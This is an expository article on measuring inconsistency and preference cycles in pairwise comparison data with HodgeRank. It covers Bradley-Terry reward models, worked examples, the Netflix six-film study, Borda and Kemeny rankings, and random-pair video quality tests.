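# Detecting inconsistency and cycles in human preference data with graph decompositions

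## Pairwise preferences, reward scores and cycles

Pairwise preference data record which of two items a person preferred. Statisticians and psychologists have built scales from such choices since the 1920s, for uses including consumer studies and sports tournaments, and developers of AI chatbots now collect them in bulk to teach their systems which answers people like. The usual next step is to reduce the choices to one score per item, which works only if the choices are consistent. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their answers. Graph decompositions measure how much of this inconsistency a dataset contains by treating the comparisons as flows on a graph and separating the part that scores can explain from the part that forms cycles.

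### From a choice to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a preference record. A student asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's e-mail about a late assignment. One response recommends an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. The record consists of the prompt, the two responses and the choice, which in this example is the polite response.

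For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues had three to five people rate each pair of responses on a scale from -3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justify the rating in a sentence or two. They then kept the three ratings that agreed best, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. These steps remove much of the disagreement before anyone trains on the data.

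What developers train on such records is a scalar reward model: a neural network, usually a language model with its last layer replaced, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then tune the chatbot towards responses with high numbers. The link between the numbers and the recorded choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for that of B. Then

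P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of log 2, about 0.69, means odds of two to one in favor of the higher-scored option.

Training minimises the average, over all records, of the loss

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)).

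If the network scores the polite e-mail one point above the rude one, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Each training step raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one, with larger changes when the current scores give the recorded choice a lower probability. If two thirds of raters choose A over B, the average loss on that pair is lowest when A's score is log 2 above B's.

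The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its result. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, therefore sets the zero point separately, by shifting the rewards so that responses written by its labellers average zero.

### Scores around a triangle

With two responses there is only one gap, and some pair of scores will always produce it. With three responses there are three gaps, and there may be no scores that produce all of them. Suppose twenty people judge each pair of responses A, B and C to a prompt. Thirteen prefer A to B, sixteen prefer B to C, and nineteen prefer A to C.

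*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) provides the terms for describing such data. The comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge for each pair that someone compared. Each edge has a margin, which measures how strongly people prefer one item to the other. One simple margin is the share of votes for an item minus the share against, which here is 0.3 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C. Together the margins form an edge flow, in which reversing the order of a pair reverses the sign, so C over A is −0.9.

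These margins fit a set of scores perfectly. Give A 0.4, B 0.1 and C −0.5, and every margin equals the difference of two scores. There is a quick check that does not require finding the scores. Walk round the triangle from A to B to C and back to A, adding up the differences:

(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0.

Each score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero for any scores, including in longer loops. The margins above meet this condition, since 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.

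If thirteen of the twenty instead prefer C to A, the sum of the three margins becomes 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.2, and no scores can match them. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Jiang and colleagues showed that any edge flow still splits in exactly one way into a ranking component, made of score differences, and a cyclic component containing the rest.

Votes can fail the check even without a cycle. If fourteen of the twenty prefer A to C, the majorities rank the options A, B, C, but the sum is 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.5. Scores can then match the order but not the sizes of the majorities. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward model give the majority's favourite in each pair the higher score. They prove that, barring ties, such a model exists exactly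 when there is no Condorcet cycle. The Bradley-Terry model requires more, because its scores determine the probabilities as well as the order.

The sizes also depend on how one defines the margin. Jiang and colleagues list log-odds as an alternative to vote shares, and log-odds are the natural choice for a Bradley-Terry model. On that scale, the first set of votes gives 0.62 + 1.39 − 2.94 = −0.94, so the same sixty answers that fitted perfectly as vote shares are now inconsistent. A Condorcet cycle remains after the change of scale because its three terms keep the same sign and cannot cancel. Smaller residuals may disappear, so readers need to know which margin was used to calculate them.

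### Three ways to get a cycle

Random error can produce cycles even when a rater has a consistent ranking. If a rater ranks A above B above C but slips on each pair independently with probability e, the three answers form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). That is 9% if one answer in ten is a slip, and 25% if the rater answers at random. Taking the majority of three votes per pair reduces the 9% to under 3%.

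Averaging out errors by collecting more votes depends on the errors being independent, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that they are in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Such answers can lean in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, a difference that more votes of the same kind would not have averaged away.

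Cycles can also arise when no rater makes a mistake. The standard example, from the eighteenth-century voting theorist Condorcet, requires only three people, each with a consistent ranking.

| Pair | Rater 1 (A, then B, then C) | Rater 2 (B, then C, then A) | Rater 3 (C, then A, then B) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 |

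Each margin around the loop is 1/3, so the margins sum to 1. In log-odds the sum is 3 log 2, about 2.08, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) points out for a cycle of this strength. A scalar reward model fits this cycle best by scoring all three responses equally, which predicts an even split on each pair, even though two thirds of the raters prefer the same response in each pair.

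Raters can disagree without producing a cycle, so a small cyclic component is not evidence that they like the same things. Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found a cycle in about 6% of them. If half the raters rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every margin is zero and the edge flow is perfectly consistent, although the two groups disagree about every pair. Deep differences between people are common. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that, within each country, people varied widely in whether they chose responses with traditional or secular values.

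Finally, a single person's own preferences can form a cycle. A rater might choose the more informative response unless the gap is only one point, and then choose the warmer one. Suppose A scores 1 for information and 3 for warmth, B scores 2 and 2, and C scores 3 and 1. The rater picks A over B and B over C for warmth, but picks C over A for information because that gap is two points. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people do this consistently and predictably under the right conditions. He used a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rises a little and the prize falls a little from one gamble to the next, so that people choose by prize when two gambles are close in the series and by chance of winning when they are far apart. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* reuses this design.

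Researchers have disputed ever since whether such people are truly intransitive. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) write in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because the statistical analysis did not allow for participants having different true orders. People who change their minds can also appear intransitive. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, by Kalenscher and colleagues, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reclassified the study's participants using two standard models of transitive but variable choice. One model assumes that a person draws a new transitive ranking on each occasion. Over many repetitions, someone who rotated through the three rankings in the table above would favor one option in each pair by two to one, and these majority choices would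 form a cycle even though the person never held a cyclic preference.

Evidence on whether people hold cyclic preferences is mixed. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce and gives mixed motives within one test as a possible cause. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded that the cycles they saw were real preferences and not noise. The two findings are probably compatible, because Butler and Pogrebna, like Tversky, gave their options a structure known to produce cycles, which everyday choices seldom have. Chatbot responses trade off accuracy, length and tone, so they may come closer to that structure than most things people compare. Liu and colleagues set the question aside by assuming that every rater has a strict ranking.

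### What counts as an item

These cycles can appear only if the data contain a loop, which depends on what the nodes represent. The obvious choice is for the nodes to be responses to one prompt. A prompt with only two responses then has a single edge and cannot show a cycle, however many people vote on it or however strongly they disagree. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* records have only two responses per prompt. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, has four raters for each of 10,461 pairs, but those pairs cover 5,323 prompts, an average of about two pairs per prompt, and a triangle needs three.

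Collecting more responses per prompt does not always make cycles detectable, because some ways of asking rule them out. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so it cannot show that one person's preferences are intransitive, and only pooled rankings from several people can produce a cycle. In the Community Alignment dataset of Zhang and colleagues, raters pick one favourite out of four, and at least ten people judged each of about 2,582 sets. Suppose five of ten pick A, three pick B and two pick C. The odds are then 5 to 3 for A over B, 3 to 2 for B over C and 5 to 2 for A over C, and 5/3 times 3/2 is exactly 5/2. Within one such set, the log-odds around any loop always sum to zero, so the answers fit a Bradley-Terry model regardless of what the ten people would have said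 if asked about each pair.

The nodes can instead be whole AI models. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, use votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, and summarise each pair of models by a margin between −1 and 1. Triangles can then appear even if every prompt had only two responses, because the same model is compared with different rivals on different prompts. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* responses came from 17 models, so grouping them by model would give a graph with up to 136 edges instead of thousands of disconnected ones. Cycles in such a graph are harder to interpret, however, because different pairs of models may have been compared on different prompts by different voters. A cycle could mean only that A beat B mostly on programming questions while C beat A mostly on letters to professors.

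Preferences can also be analyzed between groups of similar responses, a level between single responses and whole models. A reward model works at this level because it has to score responses outside its training data by their similarity to responses in it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) locates cycles in training data at this level, in clusters of conflicting labels on similar prompts and responses. Which responses count as similar depends on the network's internal representation, and Dong and colleagues show how much this matters with a three-response example. If the representation is too coarse to distinguish A from C in the Condorcet cycle from the table, the graph has only two nodes, B and the merged pair. A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, so the edge between the two nodes is, on average, a tie. The graph no longer contains the cycle, and the model can only assign A and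 C equal scores, which loses the two-to-one preference for C over A.

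## HodgeRank and the ranking of six Netflix films

HodgeRank uses regression to separate the ranking component from the cyclic component. Jiang and colleagues named it after Hodge theory, the branch of geometry they took it from. The algebra is much older. Zwicker (2016), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, notes that the same split underlies Kirchhoff's 1847 laws for electrical circuits, and that H. P. Young first applied it to majority votes in 1974. HodgeRank extended it to data in which many pairs are missing and some pairs have far more raters than others.

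### Fitting the scores

HodgeRank first averages the margins from all raters who compared items i and j to get the edge's margin, Y(i,j). The edge's weight, w(i,j), is usually the number of those raters. Pairs that nobody compared have no edge, so the analyst does not have to guess the missing answers. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses this method to rank language models, with the share of wins minus the share of losses as the margin.

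The next step is to find the scores s whose differences come closest to the margins. HodgeRank minimises

Σ w(i,j) · [Y(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))]²,

where the sum runs over all compared pairs. At the minimum, every item i satisfies

Σⱼ w(i,j) · (s(i) − s(j)) = Σⱼ w(i,j) · Y(i,j).

The right-hand side is the item's net margin, its weighted wins minus its weighted losses. The left-hand side is the graph's Laplacian matrix multiplied by the scores. The Laplacian has a row and a column for each item. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of that item's edges, and each other entry is minus the weight of the edge between the two items, or zero if there is no edge. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores are usually set to sum to zero. If the graph is connected, exactly one set of scores then solves the equations.

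Subtracting the fitted score differences from the margins leaves the cyclic component. The equations make the fitted differences match each item's net margin, so the remainder has a net margin of zero at every item. Each item's positive margins in the remainder cancel its negative ones, so the remainder consists only of cycles.

Suppose a triangle has equal weights and margins of 0.6 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. A's net margin is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and B and C each have −0.2. The equation for A is 2s(A) − s(B) − s(C) = 0.4. Because the scores sum to zero, the left side equals 3s(A), so A's score is 0.133. In the same way, B and C each get −0.067.

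| Pair | Margin | Ranking component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C over A | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sum of squares | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

The cyclicity ratio is 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. The regression still returns a ranking, with A first and B and C tied, but that ranking accounts for only 14% of the flow.

The weights can change this result a good deal, so two datasets with the same vote shares can have very different cyclicity ratios if different numbers of people judged each pair. Suppose eighty people judged A against B and only twenty judged each of the other pairs, with the same three margins as before. The fit now matches the A-B margin more closely. The residual falls to 0.13 on that edge and rises to 0.53 on the other two, the cyclicity ratio drops to 39%, and C moves ahead of B.

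### Local and global cycles

The cyclic component divides further. For a connected comparison graph with a positive weight on every edge, the decomposition theorem states that any edge flow is the sum of three parts in exactly one way:

Y = ranking component + local cycles + global cycles.

The local part is a combination of flows around single triangles. The global part sums to zero around every triangle and has a net margin of zero at every item, but its sum around at least one longer loop is not zero. The three parts are orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two of them and the weights edge by edge, then adding the products, gives zero. Their squared sizes therefore add up to the squared size of the whole flow, as 0.08 and 0.48 add up to 0.56 in the table, so the cyclicity ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

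The cyclic and ranking components are orthogonal because score differences sum to zero around any loop. If a cyclic component has the same value c on each edge of a triangle, multiplying it by any ranking component edge by edge and adding the products gives c times the sum of the score differences, which is zero. With unequal weights, the cyclic component on each edge is c divided by that edge's weight. The weighted sum multiplies each product by the same weight, so the weights cancel and the total is still zero.

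The last step of the proof uses the gradient, which turns scores into differences, and the curl, which adds up the margins around each triangle. The curl of a gradient is always zero. As in any least-squares problem, every flow splits into a gradient and a remainder orthogonal to all gradients. The triangle cycles lie inside that remainder, by the calculation above, and the part of the remainder orthogonal to them is the global part. The argument is not specific to rankings. *Analysis of the inference of ratings and rankings in complex networks* (2024) states the theorem for any two linear maps whose product is zero, and *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (2015) describes a large part of Hodge theory as the linear algebra of such matrices.

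An example with four items shows how the local and global parts differ. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, all by the same margin, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. Every item wins once and loses once by the same amount, so all four scores are zero and the whole flow is cyclic. The graph has no triangles, so the cycle is global.

Now suppose people also compare A with C and split evenly, which adds a diagonal with margin zero. The square becomes two triangles, A-B-C and A-C-D, and the margins around each add up to 2m. The flow is the sum of two cycles of size m, one around each triangle, which cancel on the diagonal because they run along it in opposite directions. The entire cycle is now local, although the four original margins haven't changed. Whether a cycle is local or global therefore depends on which pairs people compared as well as on what they preferred.

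If people have compared every pair, any longer loop breaks up into triangles in this way, and there are no global cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) relies on this fact. It models the underlying preference for every pair of competitors, including pairs that never met, so it needs only scores and local cycles. Global cycles also tend to disappear from incomplete graphs when people compare enough randomly chosen pairs.

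On a complete graph, scores therefore fit perfectly if the margins around every triangle sum to zero. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with exchange rates between seven currencies in November 2007. If the margin is the logarithm of the exchange rate, a triangle with a nonzero sum means that someone could profit by trading three currencies in a circle. The triangles in their table sum to zero apart from rounding, so longer chains of trades could not make a profit either, and one price per currency reproduces all the rates.

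Jiang and colleagues argue that if most of the inconsistency is local, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the order of widely separated ones can still be trusted. For example, diners' preferences may form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all diners prefer the second group to the first. The theorem does not guarantee this rule of thumb, because on a complete graph even a cycle that joins the best item, the worst and one from the middle is local. An analyst has to check which triangles contain the inconsistency before trusting the broad order.

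The global part is harder to trace to particular comparisons because it usually spreads over almost every edge. Jiang and colleagues propose finding the comparisons behind it by adding triangle cycles to the residual until as few edges as possible are nonzero. This should leave a short loop that someone can inspect.

The second stage can also take far more computation than the first. Finding the scores for n items takes on the order of n³ arithmetic operations. Isolating the local cycles requires solving a second least-squares problem with one unknown for every triangle. A complete graph on 100 items has 161,700 triangles, and in the worst case the number of operations grows as n⁹. Solvers that exploit missing edges need fewer operations, and *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010) gives guidance on numerical methods for such problems. Many analyses can skip the second stage, because the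 cyclicity ratio requires only the scores and one subtraction.

### How the margin scale creates residuals

The residual can be nonzero even when all raters agree and their preferences contain no cycle. Suppose every rater prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Measured as vote shares, all three margins are 1. No scores can reproduce these margins, because if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, A must be 2 above C. The best-fitting scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, which give gaps of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. Each edge is off by 1/3, so the cyclicity ratio is (3 × 1/9)/3, or 1/9. About 11% of the flow is therefore in the cyclic component.

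More items make this worse. When everyone gives the same ranking of n items, the cyclicity ratio is (n − 2)/(3n), which is 22% for six items and approaches a third as n grows. Luo and Liu point out that, when every pair has a single clear winner, the ranking share falls linearly with the number of cyclic triangles. With six items, the cyclicity ratio starts at 22% and rises by about 9 percentage points with each cyclic triangle.

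Zwicker calls a loop like this hidden because it appears only after one subtracts the ranking component. An overt cycle is visible in the majorities themselves. In the example with unanimous raters, the hidden loop comes entirely from the scale, which caps every margin at 1.

Jiang and colleagues list four scales for data in which people rate items rather than compare them directly. The last column of the table below shows the result on each scale for three viewers who rated films X and Y. The first gave X 5 stars and Y 4, the second gave X 2 and Y 1, and the third gave X 3 and Y 5.

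| Scale | Margin of X over Y | Three viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference | Average of X's stars minus Y's | 0 |
| Score ratio | Average of log(X's stars / Y's stars) | 0.14 |
| Win share | Share who rate X higher minus share who rate Y higher | 0.33 |
| Log-odds | Log of the share who rate X at least as high, divided by the share who rate Y at least as high | 0.69 |

The same ratings produce a tie on the first scale and a win for X on the other three. Score differences do not change if a viewer adds a star to every film, and score ratios do not change if a viewer doubles every rating. Win shares and log-odds depend only on which film each viewer rated higher, so they treat ratings of five and one the same as ratings of three and two.

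The scales also differ in what can produce a residual. If the same people rate every item, the average difference between two items equals the difference between their average ratings, so the average ratings fit perfectly as scores. The same holds for the ratio scale, using the average logarithms of the ratings. On these two scales, a residual can arise only when different people rated different pairs. Win shares and log-odds can leave a residual even when everyone rates everything, as in the case of Condorcet's three voters.

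In *The Network HHD*, Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) prove that on the log-odds scale the cyclic component is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. For a triangle of items A, B and C, this means the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equals the chance of all three opposite results.

A residual on the log-odds scale is therefore evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, which is a weaker finding than a cycle. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer A to C. The log-odds are all 1, so the cyclicity ratio is again 1/9, even though the majorities rank A above B and B above C. Given the first two percentages, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88% prefer A to C. The scale also fails when raters are unanimous, because the log-odds are then infinite.

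### The six films

Jiang and colleagues tested HodgeRank on ratings that Netflix had released for a competition to predict its customers' tastes. The data cover about 17,000 films, 480,000 customers and 74 months, from November 1999 to December 2005. Each customer rated only 209 films on average, so about 99% of the possible ratings are missing. The comparison graph is still almost complete, because a pair of films has a margin if even one customer rated both, and only 0.22% of pairs lack one.

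Only 25 films had ratings in every month, and Jiang and colleagues chose six of these whose average rating had drifted. The averages of *Shakespeare in Love*, *Witness* and *October Sky* fell, while those of *The Waterboy*, *Interview with the Vampire* and *Dune* rose. Drift makes overall averages hard to compare, because they mix ratings from periods when viewers may have used the star scale differently. To reduce this problem, Jiang and colleagues used a pair of ratings only if the same customer had given both in the same month. They computed scores on three of the four scales and left out log-odds, which they say gave poor results.

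Scores from the Movie Review Query Engine (MRQE), an online directory of film reviews, served as an outside reference. The table shows each film's rank by each method, with its score in brackets.

| Film | Win share | Score ratio | Score difference | Average stars | MRQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shakespeare in Love* | 1 (0.138) | 2 (0.078) | 1 (0.247) | 2 (3.87) | 1 (85) |
| *Witness* | 3 (0.107) | 1 (0.088) | 2 (0.217) | 3 (3.86) | 2 (77) |
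| *October Sky* | 2 (0.111) | 3 (0.078) | 3 (0.213) | 1 (3.93) | 3 (76) |
| *The Waterboy* | 6 (−0.252) | 6 (−0.162) | 6 (−0.464) | 6 (3.38) | 4 (66) |
| *Interview with the Vampire* | 4 (−0.012) | 4 (−0.012) | 4 (−0.031) | 4 (3.71) | 5 (65) |
| *Dune* | 5 (−0.092) | 5 (−0.069) | 5 (−0.183) | 5 (3.49) | 6 (44) |
| Cyclicity ratio | 0.30% | 1.15% | 0.77% | – | – |

All three cyclicity ratios are very low, so one score per film describes these average preferences almost perfectly. On a complete graph of six items with equal weights, margins of the same sizes but random directions would give an average ratio of 67%. Luo and Liu have since built a significance test on this kind of comparison.

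The ratios can be low even when viewers disagree. The largest gap between two films on the win-share scale is 0.39, which corresponds to a split of about 70 to 30 if nobody gave the two films the same rating. If every viewer had ranked the six films in the same order, the cyclicity ratio on that scale would have been 22%, more than seventy times the 0.30% that Jiang and colleagues found. Disagreement helps the scores fit here because it keeps the margins well below 1, which leaves room for wider gaps between films further apart in the ranking.

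The study also could not have detected viewers with cyclic preferences, because each viewer's stars are already a set of scores, which cannot form a cycle. For the score-difference and score-ratio scales, the residual can come only from differences between pairs in which customers rated the films and in which months. The 0.77% and 1.15% in effect measure how much it matters who rated which films and when.

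Jiang and colleagues consider the win-share ranking the best of the three because it has the lowest cyclicity ratio, and they say it predicts the MRQE order better than the average ratings do. Of the fifteen pairs of films, the average ratings put four in the opposite order to MRQE, and the win-share scores put three. The score-difference ranking comes closest, with two, although its cyclicity ratio is more than twice that of win shares. A lower ratio shows that the scores fit the margins better on that scale, but not that the resulting order is right. The MRQE order, which reflects reviewers' opinions, is also an imperfect measure of what Netflix customers liked. Every method based on customer ratings put *The Waterboy* last, while MRQE has it fourth.

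The study's more useful result concerns individual pairs. The relative curl compares the inconsistency of a triangle with the score gap between two of its items:

relative curl = (sum of the margins around the triangle) / (3 × score gap).

Dividing the sum by three gives the average cyclic flow on each edge. If the relative curl is greater than 1 in absolute value, this cyclic flow is larger than the gap between the two items' scores, and their order is doubtful. In the hand-worked triangle, the relative curl for A and B is 0.4/0.2 = 2.

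Six films form twenty triangles with three edges each, which gives sixty relative curls. Only two exceeded 1, both for the edge between *Witness* and *October Sky*. They were 3.60 in the triangle with *The Waterboy* and 4.13 in the triangle with *Interview with the Vampire*. The rankings in the table also disagree on this pair, with *Witness* ahead of *October Sky* on score differences and ratios but behind it on win shares and average stars.

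These values are large mainly because the score gap is small. Jiang and colleagues do not state which scale they used for the curls, but the two films are only 0.004 apart on both the score-difference and win-share scales. With that gap, the margins around the two triangles would sum to only about 0.04 and 0.05, or about 0.015 of a star per edge on the score-difference scale. The relative curl correctly marks the order as unreliable, but it reflects a near tie rather than a strong cycle.

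Six popular films, chosen because their ratings drifted, are too few to show how consistent film ratings are in general. The graph is also complete, so it has no global cycles, and the example does not test the part of the method designed for missing comparisons.

### Borda, Kemeny and other rankings

When people have compared every pair equally often, the regression gives each item a score equal to the sum of its margins divided by the number of items. If the raters give full rankings and the margins are win shares, these scores put the items in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method from 1781. Each voter gives an item one point for every item ranked below it. HodgeRank thus extends the Borda count to incomplete and uneven data, and it shares the Borda count's weaknesses.

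Suppose three voters rank the items A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but the Borda count puts B first with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2. HodgeRank produces the same order. The margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 1 for B over C, which give scores of 0.27 for B, 0.13 for A and −0.4 for C. B comes first because all five voters prefer it to C. If C is removed, A moves ahead of B even though every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

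The cyclicity ratio here is 31%, even though the majorities form no cycle. The cyclic component is large enough that the Borda order of A and B is the reverse of their majority order. Zwicker attributes such differences to the cyclic component, since the two orders always agree when it is zero.

The Kemeny ranking avoids this outcome. It is the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over all voters. In the example, the order A, B, C has four disagreements, because two voters disagree with each of A's two wins, while B, A, C has five. An item that beats every other item always comes first in a Kemeny ranking. The Borda count guarantees only that such an item will finish above one that loses to every other. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin that the Kemeny winner always finishes above the Kemeny loser in the Borda order, and the Borda winner above the Borda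 loser in the Kemeny order, but that otherwise the two methods can produce entirely different orders.

Another way to find the Kemeny ranking is to draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair, weighted by the number of votes and the margin, and then remove the set of arrows with the lowest total weight that leaves no cycles. This set is called a minimum feedback arc set. In the hand-worked triangle with margins of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the lowest-weight arrow is the one from C to A, and removing it gives the order A, B, C. HodgeRank instead spreads the inconsistency over all three edges and leaves B and C tied.

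Kemeny rankings are hard to compute. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. Zwicker traces the difficulty to the cyclic component. When this component is zero, the Kemeny ranking is the same as the Borda ranking, which can be found by adding up each item's margins and sorting the totals. *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (2020) uses the same decomposition to show that, under certain models of the votes, the problem remains hard even after random noise has altered the worst cases. Practical systems use approximations. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which deals with AI systems' preference judgments, removes arrows greedily to approximate a Kemeny ranking.

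The measures of inconsistency for these methods involve a similar choice. Slater's index is the smallest number of arrows one has to reverse to remove all cycles, and computing it is also NP-hard. Kendall's index counts cyclic triangles, which is quick but requires a comparison of every pair. Strang and colleagues favor the squared size of the cyclic component because it is quick to compute on any graph and responds to the sizes of the margins. Because it responds to these sizes, it can be positive when the other two measures are zero, as it is for unanimous raters.

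The choice of method can determine the ranking, even among methods that are easy to compute. *Pairwise ranking* (Tran, 2011) compares HodgeRank with two alternatives. The principal eigenvector method, common in business decisions, uses ratios and gives an item more credit for beating highly scored rivals. The tropical eigenvector method minimises the largest single error, while HodgeRank minimises the sum of squared errors. With three items, all three methods give the same scores. Tran proves that with four or more items, for any two of these methods and any two orders, there is a set of comparisons from which the first method produces one order and the second method the other.

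The proof shows that such data exist, but not that they are common. Tran also proves that the difference between the HodgeRank scores and the tropical scores depends only on the cyclic component, so the two methods agree when it is zero. Their rankings can differ when the cycles are large compared with the score gaps. In one of Tran's examples with four items, HodgeRank gives the order 3, 4, 1, 2 and the tropical method gives 1, 3, 2, 4. Saaty's consistency index, a standard check for comparisons expressed as ratios, is 0.07 in this example, below the recommended limit of 0.1, but the cyclicity ratio of the logarithms is about 87%. Every ratio in the data is between 0.63 and 1.57, so all the preferences are weak. Saaty's index is low because the inconsistencies are small in absolute terms, while the cyclicity ratio is high because they are large relative to the preferences.

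## Crowdsourced video ratings and sparse comparison graphs

The six Netflix films formed a complete graph because customers had rated every pair. Researchers who collect new comparisons usually have to leave some pairs out, because each answer takes a person's time. The choice of pairs affects the size of the residual and the accuracy of the scores. Much of the evidence on this comes from tests of video quality.

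### Comparing videos in random pairs

Engineers who design video compression need to know how good the results look to viewers. The usual method is to have people rate each video from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and average the ratings. *Random Partial Paired Comparison for Subjective Video Quality Assessment via HodgeRank* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) lists three problems with such ratings: the steps of the scale have no exact meaning, people interpret them differently, and careless raters are hard to spot. Choosing the better of two videos is easier, but it requires many more answers. Rating fifteen distorted versions of a video takes 15 answers, while comparing those versions and the original in every possible pair takes 120.

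Xu and colleagues used 160 videos from LIVE, a public database with ten original videos and fifteen distorted versions of each. The distortions came from compression and from simulated data loss on internet and wireless connections. Viewers compared only versions of the same original, so the comparisons form ten separate graphs of 16 videos each, with 1,200 pairs in total. One person would need 10 to 14 hours to judge every pair, and guidelines for such tests limit a session to half an hour.

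Statisticians have long had fixed plans for dividing pairs among raters, but these are hard to follow on the internet, where nobody controls who takes part or how long they stay. Xu and colleagues proposed giving each person a random selection of pairs instead. To test the idea, they collected a complete dataset and checked how well random subsets reproduced the full ranking. The 209 participants made 41,800 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 38,400, or 32 for every pair.

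These data are probably cleaner than those a real online crowd would produce. In *HodgeRank on Random Graphs*, Yao (2011) describes the participants as undergraduates in a laboratory. A follow-up by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2012), *HodgeRank on Random Graphs for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, adds that the discarded comparisons included inconsistent ones.

Xu and colleagues tried four margin scales and chose the arcsine of the vote-share margin, which had the lowest cyclicity ratio. On this scale, sampling error is about the same size whether a vote is close or lopsided. The table shows their 2011 results, averaged over 100 random draws. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

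| Data used | Kendall's tau with the full ranking | Cyclicity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 votes on every pair | 1 | 16.1% |
| A random 75% of the pairs from each of the 32 rounds | 0.972 | 17.4% |
| A random 75% of all votes | 0.970 | 17.3% |
| Any number of votes that covers at least 75% of the pairs | 0.934 | 22.6% |

A tau of 0.97 means about two of the 120 pairs changed order, and 0.934 means about four. The cyclicity ratio rose in the smaller samples because fewer votes per pair leave more random error in each margin. A random draw of about 4% of the votes, or roughly 150 per original video, was enough to include three quarters of the pairs.

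In another experiment, Xu and colleagues removed whole pairs and kept all the votes on the rest. When fewer than 25% of the pairs remained, global cycles (those around loops longer than a triangle) made up more than half of the cyclic component. Their share fell quickly as the researchers added pairs, and reached zero when more than 70% of the pairs were included. By then tau was above 0.9 and the total cyclicity ratio had settled just below 20%.

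Global cycles fell because new pairs completed triangles, which made global inconsistency local, just as adding a diagonal to the square of four items divided it into two triangles. The votes on each pair did not change, so the fall does not mean that people became more consistent.

Xu and colleagues want to avoid global cycles because the winner then depends on which pairs are compared. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A by equal margins. Leaving out the comparison of D with A puts A first, while leaving out the comparison of A with B puts B first. Omitting a comparison from a three-item cycle has the same effect, so a design without global cycles does not prevent the problem.

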